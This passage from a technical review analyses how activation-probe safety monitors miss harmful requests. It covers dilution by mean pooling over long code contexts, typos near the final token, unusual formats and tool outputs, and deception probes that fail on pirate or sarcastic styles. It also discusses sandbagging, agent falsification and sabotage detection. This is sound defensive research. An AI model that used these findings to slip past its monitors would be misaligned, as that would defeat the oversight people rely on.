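An openly fictional story may also affect a model differently from a role the model plays. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) finds that representations of whether statements are factual changed much less after two science-fiction stories than after conversations in which the model played a role. But this test used questions asked after the story, and it measured factuality rather than harm.

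If a rewrite hides the harm in a prompt, the signal may still appear in the answer. Chua and colleagues found strong harmfulness activation while the model was writing harmful replies to both persona prompts and reworded requests. They measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which a live monitor could not identify in advance. Their result therefore shows that the signal is present, but not how often a probe with a fixed threshold would detect it. The Gemini study monitored only inputs, so it did not test whether the signal appears in answers.

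## Why do probes miss short harmful passages in long contexts?

When a probe averages over the whole prompt, it can dilute the signal from a few revealing tokens in a story, and longer prompts dilute it more. When Kramár and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, their mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13% of the requests, compared with 13.69% of short requests. A probe with a different pooling rule missed only 3.03% of the long ones.

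### Dilution under a mean, false alarms under a maximum

Suppose a probe gives +4 to each harmful token and −2 to every other token, and flags a prompt when the pooled score exceeds 0. A prompt of n tokens contains 50 harmful ones. Its mean score is

(50 × 4 + (n − 50) × (−2)) / n = −2 + 300/n

In a 100-token prompt the mean is +1, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt the mean is −1.97, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful tokens. The mean drops below 0 once the prompt is longer than 150 tokens.

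A lower threshold would help only if ordinary text always scored exactly −2. Suppose token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. The mean over 10,000 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the harmful passage raises the mean by 0.03, or 1.5 standard deviations. Over 900,000 tokens, the passage raises the mean by only about a sixth of a standard deviation, because its contribution shrinks as 1/n while the noise shrinks as 1/√n. Differences in topic and style can also shift a document's mean score, and this shift doesn't shrink with length.

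Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, since 50 tokens at +4 give a maximum of +4 in a prompt of any length. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each benign token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probe flags a benign prompt of 900,000 tokens with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%

For a 1,000-token prompt, the probability is 0.1%. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore see almost no sign of the problem.

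Reducing the 59% to 1% requires a false-alarm rate of about one token in 90 million. If token scores followed a bell curve, the developer could reach that rate by raising the threshold only about 0.8 standard deviations, which might reduce recall only slightly. But a real probe's extreme scores may not follow a bell curve, and checking such a low rate takes hundreds of millions of benign tokens.

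In practice, false alarms also cluster. He and colleagues found that their comparison probes put a lot of weight on technical terms and so flagged some benign exchanges about sensitive subjects. For a given false-alarm rate per token, clustering means that fewer benign documents trigger an alarm than the calculation that assumes independence predicts. The documents that do are more likely to be about security or biology, where a false alarm affects people doing legitimate work.

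### Five pooling rules

Kramár and colleagues compared several rules for combining token scores. In the table, s_j is the linear probe's score for token j. The last three rules first pass each activation through a small neural network, then compute a value u_j for how harmful the token looks. Two of them also compute a positive weight a_j for how much the token counts.

| Pooling rule | Score of a prompt |
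|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n |
| Moving average | The largest E_j, where E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_(j−1) and E_0 = 0 |
| Attention | Σ a_j u_j / Σ a_j, summed over all tokens |
| MultiMax | The largest u_j |
| Rolling-window attention | The largest value of Σ a_j u_j / Σ a_j over any w consecutive tokens |

The weight a_j is exp(q · y_j) and the value u_j is v · y_j, where y_j is the network's output for token j, and q and v are learned vectors. The formulas describe one head, which is one pair of q and v, but attention and MultiMax probes can have several heads and add up their scores.

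The moving-average probe comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. It is trained in the same way as the mean probe and differs only in the pooling applied after training. McKenzie and colleagues introduced the maximum over rolling means, and Kramár and colleagues added the attention weights, with a default window of ten tokens.

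The next table applies each rule to the example, with one head and all 50 harmful tokens next to each other. It assumes that a token scoring +4 has 100 times the weight of an ordinary one for attention, and that all tokens in the rolling window have equal weights. The last column gives the results for a benign prompt of 10,000 tokens, one of which happens to score +4.

| Pooling rule | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens | Benign, one stray token |
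|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.00 | −1.97 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Attention | +3.94 | +0.01 | −1.97 | −1.94 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | +4.00 | +4.00 | +4.00 | +1.00 |
| MultiMax | +4.00 | +4.00 | +4.00 | +4.00 |
| Rolling window, w = 10 | +4.00 | +4.00 | +4.00 | −1.40 |

Attention only delays dilution. With a weight ratio of 100, the probe's score falls below 0 at about 10,000 tokens. Keeping the score positive at 900,000 tokens would require a ratio of about 9,000, and training on short prompts does little to produce such an extreme value.

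Another way to see the difference is to update the score one token at a time, which Kramár and colleagues show is possible for attention probes too:

new score = old score + β × (value of the new token − old score)

For the mean, β is 1/n, so the 900,000th token moves the score only about a millionth of the way towards its own value. For attention, β is the new token's share of the total weight so far, which also tends to shrink as the prompt grows. For the moving average, β is always α, so with α = 0.5 each new token moves the average halfway towards its own value, no matter how much text came before.

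A large α also makes the moving average sensitive to a single stray token. With the α of 0.1 that He and colleagues used, the moving average's last entry would fall from +1.00 to −1.40, and it would take four consecutive tokens at +4 to raise a flag. It also takes four with the equally weighted ten-token window. But learned weights can remove this protection. If the stray token counted 100 times as much as each of its neighbours, the window's average would be +3.5.

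### Smoothing in Anthropic's deployed probe

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues average a probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens during training, so that one stray token with a high score cannot flag a whole exchange. When the probe is in use, they replace the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed the training objective. Each label covers a whole exchange, so ordinary training would push up the scores at the opening of a harmful exchange even when that opening is harmless. They instead give most weight to errors at the positions with the highest scores. A low score early in a harmful exchange then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confidently high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot. This addresses the weakness of maximum pooling during training, before the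 developer sets a threshold.

Probes trained with both changes missed fewer attacks than probes trained with only one, and probes trained with neither did worst. The researchers tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system. However, they cut each exchange off at 20,000 tokens, so the comparison does not show how well the probes work on prompts of several hundred thousand tokens.

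In the trial, which covered a month of production traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so it could raise far more false alarms than would be acceptable from a probe that blocks requests by itself. Neither this rate nor the 0.05% final flag rate shows how many harmful exchanges the probe missed, or whether it missed more of the long ones.

### A harmful request among codebases

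Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts to see whether they would generalize to long ones. Besides a few multi-turn attacks, the training set had 1,928 short attacks (under 10,000 tokens) and 1,206 short benign prompts. They used no long prompts for training or choosing thresholds, except in one design discussed below.

To build long benign prompts, the researchers took coding questions from user traffic and prompted Gemini to list public code repositories on related subjects. They added those with permissive licences before or after the question until the prompt nearly filled Gemini's context window. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They removed long attacks whose requests also appeared in the short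 training data.

The published miss rates correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231 long attacks, and the false positive rates to whole numbers of false positives out of 812 long benign prompts. The rates for the attention probe trained on long prompts don't fit this pattern, probably because Kramár and colleagues tested it on a different set.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
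|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling window in training, MultiMax in use | 8.12% | 1.73% | 1.85% |
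| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

The two linear probes provide the clearest evidence that pooling causes the misses. Kramár and colleagues fitted both with mean pooling, then changed the pooling rule and the threshold. With the moving average, recall rose from under 1% to 98%. The token scores must therefore still have contained a usable signal in most of the long attacks, which was lost when they were averaged over the whole context.

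The attention probe failed in the same way as the mean, as we would expect from the example. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention suffers from "overtriggering on long contexts", but in their results it did the opposite, raising no false alarms on 812 benign prompts and missing 203 of 231 attacks.

The moving average's false positive rate rose from 1.01% on short coding prompts to 13.55% on long ones. If false alarms were independent, making prompts about 14 times longer would produce this increase. The long prompts were at least 90 times longer, assuming the benign short prompts stayed under 10,000 tokens, as the attacks did. Clustering of false alarms would explain why the rate rose less than independence predicts.

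The MultiMax probe with 20 heads did much worse, flagging 1.12% of short coding prompts but 82.14% of long ones. Each head can take its maximum from a different place, so the total may combine 20 unrelated peaks from across a codebase. A similar probe with fewer heads flagged only 7.76% of the long prompts and missed 0.4% of attacks. The number of heads may not fully explain the difference, though, because Kramár and colleagues found that MultiMax results varied a lot between training runs.

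How often a probe wrongly flags long benign prompts depends on its training as well as the rule applied afterwards. With the same MultiMax rule, the probe trained with ordinary attention flagged 43.97% of these prompts, while the probe trained with rolling windows flagged 1.85%. This is probably because training with ordinary attention can leave an isolated high score in a benign prompt as long as the weighted average stays low. The rolling-window rule scores each prompt by its highest-scoring window, so training with it pushes such peaks down.

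### What a stricter threshold changes

At the stricter thresholds that Kramár and colleagues had used earlier, the mean-pooled linear probe missed every long attack. The 20-head MultiMax probe missed 0.87% of them, and its false positive rate fell from 82.14% to 23.40%. So a higher threshold removed many of the false alarms caused by taking the maximum, with little loss of recall, as the bell-curve calculation suggests. A false positive rate of 23.40% is still far too high for ordinary traffic.

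At its stricter threshold, the selected rolling-window probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of long benign prompts. Some attacks evidently scored only slightly above the looser threshold, at which the probe had seemed nearly unaffected by length.

Another probe's miss rate changed even more, from 4.76% to 30.30%. Its design came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 candidates, the search produced a design that, like MultiMax, takes the maximum over tokens. Kramár and colleagues used some long prompts to compare the candidates, so this probe's results are not a pure test of generalization from short prompts to long ones.

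The selected probe's overall error was lower than that of the linear, attention and MultiMax baselines in nearly all of the researchers' resampling tests, and statistically indistinguishable from that of the AlphaEvolve design. Its 3.03% miss rate is seven attacks out of 231, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 6%. The probe performed well on long prompts but not on other shifts, missing 42.46% of the narratives in the previous section.

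### Training on long prompts

An attention probe can handle long prompts if its training data include them. After such training, its miss rate was 1.34% and its false positive rate was 1.17%. The attention formula can therefore pick out a short request from a very long prompt, but the probe didn't learn to do so from short examples.

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. If a model's activations have 4,096 numbers per token, stored in two bytes each, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up about 7 gigabytes. The activations for the full set of long prompts did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips, so the researchers had to build software to move them in and out during training.

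Whether a factor of 22 is too much depends on how often a developer trains probes. Kramár and colleagues compared thousands of designs, so it was a serious obstacle for them. A developer who has settled on one design may find it acceptable. The long-trained probe also had a slightly lower overall error than the selected one (2.38% against 2.64%), but the uncertainty is large and the test sets apparently differed.

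The best pooling rule also depends on whether the training and test texts differ in length. On public datasets where both came from the same source, Kramár and colleagues found ordinary attention slightly better than rolling windows. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens, using a probe based on the difference between class averages. The last token gave a mean AUROC of 0.952, the maximum over all tokens 0.885 and the mean over all tokens 0.853.

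Longer texts can widen the maximum's lead over the mean. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) examines detectors of hallucinations, or false statements by a model, in answers limited to 256 or 1,024 tokens. With the higher limit, Mistral-Nemo's average answer grew from 237 to 922 tokens, and the maximum's lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points. The lead also grew on a 70-billion-parameter model, from 2.8 to 4.6 points, but stayed at about one point on an 8-billion-parameter model, whose answers grew only to 391 tokens. Dilution would produce this pattern, although false statements may be spread more widely through an answer than a single harmful request is through a prompt.

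### When the signal fades inside the model

In most language models, later text cannot change a token's activations, so a harmful request at the start of a prompt has the same activations whether or not a million tokens of code follow. If adding the code makes a probe miss that request, the cause must be pooling, the way the probe combines information across tokens. If the request comes last, the code before it can also change the request's activations. Kramár and colleagues give one miss rate for all three positions of the request combined, so their results do not separate the effect of pooling from the effect of changed activations.

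A last-token probe does no pooling, but it relies on the model to carry information about the harmful passage to the last token. *LongGuard* (2026) shows how this can fail in six content guards, which also give their verdict at a single token. As benign filler lengthened the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of the verdict token's attention that went to the unsafe passage fell to between a fifth and a third of its original value. (Attention here means the model's own mechanism for drawing on earlier tokens, not the probe's pooling rule.) The shares over all tokens add up to one, so attention to the filler left less for the unsafe passage.

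When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding filler, it received a larger share of attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so length alone did not reduce its share. Dilution by filler might also explain why prompted Flash Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks, though Kramár and colleagues did not examine its attention. Flash, a larger model, missed 6.06%, so some language models can find a short request in a very long prompt.

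### Harm spread over a long task

The long prompts in the Gemini test are synthetic and cover only cyber misuse, and a real user would rarely paste an openly harmful request next to 900,000 tokens of code. The benign long prompts contain ordinary coding questions. A long prompt about legitimate security work, such as testing a company's own defences, would probably cause more false alarms, especially for probes that use a maximum. The miss rates also don't show whether Gemini would have acted on the harmful requests.

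This test also placed all the harmful text together. If the 50 harmful tokens in the example were spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, each ten-token window would contain at most one. With equal weights, the rolling-window score would fall from +4 to −1.40 and the probe would miss the prompt, but MultiMax would still detect it. If a harmful task consists of steps that each look harmless, however, there may be no high-scoring tokens, and then none of the five rules can recover the signal from the token scores.

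*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tests a language model that reads the complete log of an AI agent's sessions to detect attacks spread across them. The monitor missed attacks among the benign material, although the longest log had 133,000 tokens, far below the model's limit of a million. It caught more of them when a separate step first reduced the log to a small selection of messages. This suggests that choosing what a monitor reads can matter more than having a context limit large enough for the whole log.

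Several recent probes for agents score a run in pieces instead of pooling over all of it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses the last token of each message in a group of agents, then combines the message scores into one risk value for the group. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) takes the maximum over the private reasoning tokens of a single model call, to catch an agent that is about to leak a secret. *Telling FIBS* (2026) scores agents step by step to detect sabotage. By contrast, one monitor that Gao tested uses the mean of all activations so far, which a new step would barely change in a long run.

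Scoring a long context in pieces limits dilution, but each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents has an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 56.8% of runs containing falsification at a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flags 1%. If a monitor flags a run whenever any turn exceeds the threshold, and false alarms are independent across turns, a benign run of 20 turns has a 33% chance of being flagged at the 2% rate and an 18% chance at the 1% rate. To flag only 1% of such runs, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.05% per turn, and at that threshold it would catch at most 18.9% of the runs with falsification.

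## Can typos, punctuation and unusual formats lower recall?

Changing even a few characters can lower recall if they are close to the token that the probe uses. In the study by David and colleagues, a probe that used only the last token of each message lost 12 points of recall to ordinary typing errors. Training it to use a slightly later token removed nearly all of the loss. Much less is known about changes of format, such as putting a request in a table or a data file.

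### How far the effect of a typo reaches

David and colleagues first measured how typos change activations, without using a probe. In 100 ordinary prompts, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and ran the prompts through three models. The typos changed the direction of the activations but hardly affected their length. At the token with the typo, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the layer and the model. Some rotation is inevitable there because the typo changes the token itself. Activations at later tokens changed much less. In the deepest layer tested in each model, the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

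The effects of several typos add up. When a second typo came 15 to 25 tokens after the first, the activations after it shifted 1.8 to 2 times as much as they did with the first typo alone.

A last-token probe is therefore exposed mainly to edits near the end of a message. To see how much an edit can change the score, suppose the activation has length R both before and after the edit, and turns by an angle θ. The straight-line distance between the two activations, called the chord length, is

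‖x′ − x‖ = 2R sin(θ/2)

The score changes by w · (x′ − x), which is at most the length of w times this distance:

|s′ − s| ≤ 2R‖w‖ sin(θ/2)

The table gives rotations at the token that marks the end of the user's message, in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the results of the formula.

| Change | Tokens before the end marker | Rotation at the end marker | Largest possible score change, in units of R‖w‖ |
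|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.06 |
| Typo in a word | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08 |
| Final question mark becomes a period | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14 |
| Final question mark becomes an unusual character | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46 |
| A different prompt | – | 34.6° | 0.59 |

Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, says that a typo rotates the activation more than switching to an unrelated prompt does. This compares the rotation measured at the typo with the rotation between prompts measured at the end marker. When both are measured at the end marker, a typo ten tokens earlier has only about a seventh of the effect of a different prompt.

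These score changes are also upper limits, reached only if the activation moves exactly along w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction would typically change the score by about 1/64 of the limit, so a large rotation does not necessarily cause a miss. Very small disturbances seem harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size or numerical precision, with the prompt unchanged, never moved a probe's accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points.

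### Recall with about three typing errors

To measure the effect on detection, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B with clean prompts from 29 public datasets. The full collection had 168,440 prompts, about a third of them malicious. The probe used the last-layer activation at the end marker. The test prompts came from the same datasets.

The researchers applied up to five edits to each test prompt: a typo in the last word, another typo earlier on, a misplaced capital, a period added or removed at the end, and a period in place of a final question mark. The egg question might become "How long shpuld I boil an ehg." The edits changed an average of 3.3 characters per message.

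Editing the prompts lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, but barely changed AUROC. David and colleagues measured the lower recall after resetting the threshold so that 1% of the edited benign prompts exceeded it. Most malicious prompts kept almost the same score, but 5% lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among benign prompts, 5% gained at least 0.185. If those gains pushed the threshold up, they account for part of the lost recall. In that case, the probe might miss fewer malicious prompts at the old threshold but raise more false alarms, though the researchers do not report results for edited prompts at that threshold.

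The models usually still understood the edited messages. For each of three models, a language-model judge compared answers to 100 clean and edited prompts. It rated the interpretation of the request as the same in about 99% of cases and the answers as equivalent in about 88%. So the probes' misses on these messages are mostly real, unlike a low score on a cipher that the model cannot read.

It is less clear how much recall a probe would lose on real traffic. David and colleagues cite evidence that over 40% of real inputs contain typing or grammatical errors, but they do not claim that their combination of edits matches what users type. They also tested probes on only one model and one layer. They cite separate work by Yu and colleagues, who changed characters in the harmful keywords of AdvBench prompts and found that probe accuracy fell from about 95% to 80% across four models. Those edits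 targeted the words that mattered most, so they are a harsher test than ordinary typing errors.

David and colleagues found that the probe's recall on clean prompts averaged only 38.9% across seven datasets left out of its training. Typing errors lowered that average by 3.5 points. The drop is small partly because recall on some datasets was already low. On the two datasets where the probe had caught more than 80% of clean malicious prompts, typing errors lowered recall by 8 and 11 points.

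### Edits near the end and edits throughout

Pooling over many tokens should make a probe less sensitive to one bad token. David and colleagues compared five probes on the edits described above and on a stress test with a typo in every second word, far more typos than most people make. In the stress test, the egg question might become "How lomg should O boil am egg?"

| Activations used by the probe | Recall lost, edits near the end | Recall lost, typo in every second word |
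|---|---|---|
| End marker only | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, neural network and mean | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, MultiMax | 0.5 | 3.9 |

No read-out did best in both tests. Averaging over the whole message lost the least when the edits were near the end, because the many unaffected tokens outweighed the few affected ones. It lost the most when typos were throughout the message. Attention and MultiMax, which can give more weight to the less affected tokens, came close to the best result in both tests. Their losses in the stress test varied by more than a point between data splits, so their small lead over the mean of the last 16 tokens may be due to chance.

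The end-marker probe lost less in the stress test than with about three edits near the end, probably because the stress test did not change the final punctuation. A more powerful classifier did not help, as a small neural network that used the same single token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe. The position of the activation therefore mattered more than the type of classifier.

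The stress test also changed the models' behaviour. The judge rated their answers equivalent to those for the clean prompts in only about two-thirds of cases, and some models complied with malicious requests they had refused in clean form. The probe's misses could therefore leave harmful answers undetected.

### Training on typos, or using a later token

David and colleagues tried two repairs that keep a linear probe on a single token. In the first, they retrained the probe on prompts with random combinations of typos, capitalization errors and punctuation changes. Recall on the edited test prompts rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, still 3.7 points below recall on clean prompts. This repair required guessing in advance which errors users would make. Most of the errors in the test were also in the training mixture, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probe would handle other kinds.

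The second repair relies on how quickly a typo's effect fades. The researchers added a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, asking the model to reflect on the message and answer clearly. They then trained the probe on the activation at the end of the suffix.

| Probe | Recall, clean | Recall, edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| Trained on edited prompts | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
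| After a fixed suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

The suffix need not affect the reply. As a model processes a message, the server stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. To run the probe, the server makes a temporary branch of this cache and processes only the suffix. It then discards the branch and generates the reply from the end of the user's message.

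For a single request to Llama-3.1-8B, the suffix added less than 4 milliseconds and about 4 megabytes of memory. With 32 requests at a time, it added 71 milliseconds (35%) for very short prompts and 135 milliseconds (3%) for prompts of about 1,500 tokens. Several probes could share the stored message, each with its own suffix. The wording can also matter. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that asking the model to classify the message helps probes generalize to new datasets, even if the class labels are meaningless.

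Distance from the typo may not fully explain why the suffix works. Moving the suffix from the end of the user's message to a separate system message reduced the remaining rotation by about 9 degrees, or roughly half. This implies that about 9 degrees remained, slightly more than a changed question mark caused at the end marker without a suffix. The suffix also raised recall on clean prompts, which have no typos, so it may make malicious and benign messages easier to separate for some other reason.

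On datasets left out of training, the suffix raised recall on clean prompts from 38.9% to 47.2%. Typos lowered recall by 4.5 points with the suffix, compared with 3.5 without it, but the probe still caught more of the malicious prompts with typos when the suffix was added (about 43%, up from 35%). The suffix had nearly eliminated the effect of typos in the main experiment, but it did not do so on these datasets.

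### Does the signal itself survive?

The suffix results show that information about malicious intent mostly survives typos, at least on familiar data, even when the last token of the message represents it poorly. Information about whether a statement is true may be more fragile. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and punctuation noise to true and false statements, then trained new probes on the altered text, so a poor result cannot be due to weights that suit only clean text.

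AUROC still fell across ten models from four families as the statements became less like ordinary text. On simple factual statements, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got steadily worse as the noise increased. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the steepest decline, while a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was barely affected.

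Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representation of truth is itself fragile. But their probes used only the last token of each statement, where David and colleagues also found the greatest damage, so a probe placed after a suffix might recover some of the signal. Judging truth also depends more on exact wording than judging harmfulness does. A misspelled city can make a fact hard to check, while a misspelled request for something dangerous is usually still recognizable. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that users are unlikely to produce the kind of punctuation noise used in the study.

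### Code, JSON, tables, emails and tool outputs

AI agents receive much of their input as structured data, so a probe trained on chat messages may often be run on formats it wasn't trained on. No published study appears to have measured an activation probe's recall on the same harmful requests in each of several formats, such as code, JSON, tables, emails and tool outputs. The available evidence comes from probes for other properties, text classifiers, and comparisons in which the content changes along with the format.

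*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) comes closest to changing only the format. It studies probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or used normally. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. When Devbunova had a language model rewrite chat messages in the layout of benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, up from 0%. Making the messages sound academic without changing their layout had almost no effect.

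She then trained a probe on both layouts for both purposes, and the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. This shows that the first probe's reliance on layout was avoidable, but the second may rely on another shortcut. One language model produced all the benchmark-style versions of chat messages in its training and test data, so the probe could have learned to recognize that model's writing. The rewrites also added answer options, so they changed more than the format.

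If a format moves every activation by the same vector δ, it changes every score by the same amount:

w · (x + δ) + b = s + w · δ

If a format shifts every probe score by the same amount, a separate threshold for each format would restore the original recall and false positive rate. *Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* (2026) found partly this pattern in search models when the same tables appeared in formats such as JSON, HTML and Markdown. Several formats moved the tables' representations in a similar direction regardless of content, but part of the shift depended on the table, and a new threshold cannot correct that part. The study also did not test harmfulness or deception probes.

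A new threshold isn't always enough for text classifiers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated detectors of prompt injection, or instructions hidden in data that an agent reads. One detector, PIGuard, classified with very high confidence a tool's message confirming a password update as an attack. At the original threshold, removing the field names from tool outputs but keeping the values cut its false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while recall stayed at about 74%. At a threshold that allowed only 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 2.1% of injections with the field names and 3.0% without them. The field names caused many of the original false alarms, but removing them did not make injections easy to distinguish from harmless outputs.

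PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack texts in one of Liu's tests, but as short prompts. When the texts appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of cases with a text from its training data and 55.8% of cases with a new one. Only nine texts were new, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that training on an attack in one format helped PIGuard detect it in another.

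Activation probes also give erratic results on tool-use data. David and colleagues tested their probes on three tool-use datasets, leaving the tested dataset out of training each time. The table shows the percentage of each dataset that the probes flagged at a fixed threshold.

| Dataset | Linear, end marker | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, malicious | 100% | 56.1% | 6.6% |
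| xLAM, benign | 92.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| APIGen-MT, benign | 99.6% | 97.2% | 97.1% |

The linear probe had perfect recall on InjecAgent, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless tool data in xLAM, so its recall is weak evidence that it detects attacks. MultiMax flagged almost none of xLAM but missed most of the malicious cases. The datasets also differ in content, so format may not be the only cause of these results. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* reports 99.2% recall for injections in tool results and 66.7% for injections in emails, code and tables. Its 6.8% false positive rate was measured on ordinary business requests, not on harmless tool results, so the higher recall may again be partly a response to the format.

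Training data can make a probe depend on format. *When Benchmarks Lie* identifies email formatting and certain code patterns as features that reveal which dataset a prompt came from. One of its benign datasets consists entirely of company emails, so a probe can learn to associate email layout with safety. This would tend to lower the probe's score for a malicious instruction in a similar email.

The text around a harmful request can lower recall even when the request stays the same. *Before the Last Token* (2026) found that last-token probes caught most plain harmful requests but missed many of them inside jailbreak templates. These templates also contain instructions meant to manipulate the model, so they change more than the format.

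The best token to probe also depends on the kind of input. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe on the last token of the user's message caught 43% of HarmBench's direct requests, while one on the last token before the model's answer caught 65%. For injections in emails, the probe on the user's last token did better, catching 71% against 29%. A developer who chose the position using only direct requests would have picked the worse one for emails.

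## Do deception probes survive a change of style, role or kind of lie?

A deception probe scores the model's own answer, so its input changes when the model adopts another style, plays a role or lies for a different reason. In tests by Kumar, a probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly, but did no better than chance when the model answered like a pirate or a five-year-old. It also scored most lies of another kind lower than truthful answers.

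### What the usual training data teach a probe

The standard method for training a deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it and tests variations. The method pairs one statement with two opposite system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), as in the Eiffel Tower example in the first section. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to the activations on the answer's tokens, leaving out the last five. Without those tokens, a sentence might stop at "The blue whale is the", which could still end in a truth or a lie, so the classifier can learn only the effect of the two instructions.

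Natarajan and colleagues report that, in the original study, probes trained this way had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). But when they used the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten datasets and was only 0.518 on sandbagging.

Natarajan and colleagues also describe false alarms on fiction, role-play and some honest answers. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. They suspect that the probe responds to a mismatch between the answer and what the role calls for.

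Kumar found further evidence that such probes respond to instructions. Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters each answered the main dataset's 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. The probes' AUROC on held-out answers was at least 0.998 for all four models. But the models often failed to lie, and 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" answers contained the correct answer. In the two models Kumar checked, the AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for both successful and failed lies.

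The check for failed lies was crude because it relied on the exact wording of a reference answer. One answer that set the musical *South Pacific* in World War II counted as a successful lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Such errors would make a difference between the two groups harder to see, but they are unlikely to hide a large one.

Kumar suggests that the probes may detect an intention to deceive, which would be useful to a monitor even when the model bungles the lie, or may simply recognize the system prompt, which Kumar thinks is more likely. AUROC already exceeded 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of the layers, so Kumar excluded the first 30% when choosing where to place the probe. A classifier that used only the words in the answers performed close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.56.

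### Eight speaking styles

To test other styles, Kumar added the same style instruction to both the honest and the dishonest prompt and ran the frozen probes on the new answers. Each of the eight styles (pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic) had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers. The mean AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite more of the cues the probes learned.

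Kumar then trained new probes on ordinary answers plus pirate, formal, robotic and poetic ones, and tested them on the other four styles. The mean AUROC on those unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the earlier collapse. However, the new 27B probe also used a different layer, which accounts for most of the improvement.

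| Probe on the 27B model | Layer | Mean AUROC, four unseen styles | AUROC, sarcastic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without styles | 27 | 0.485 | 0.489 |
| Trained without styles | 34 | 0.921 | 0.793 |
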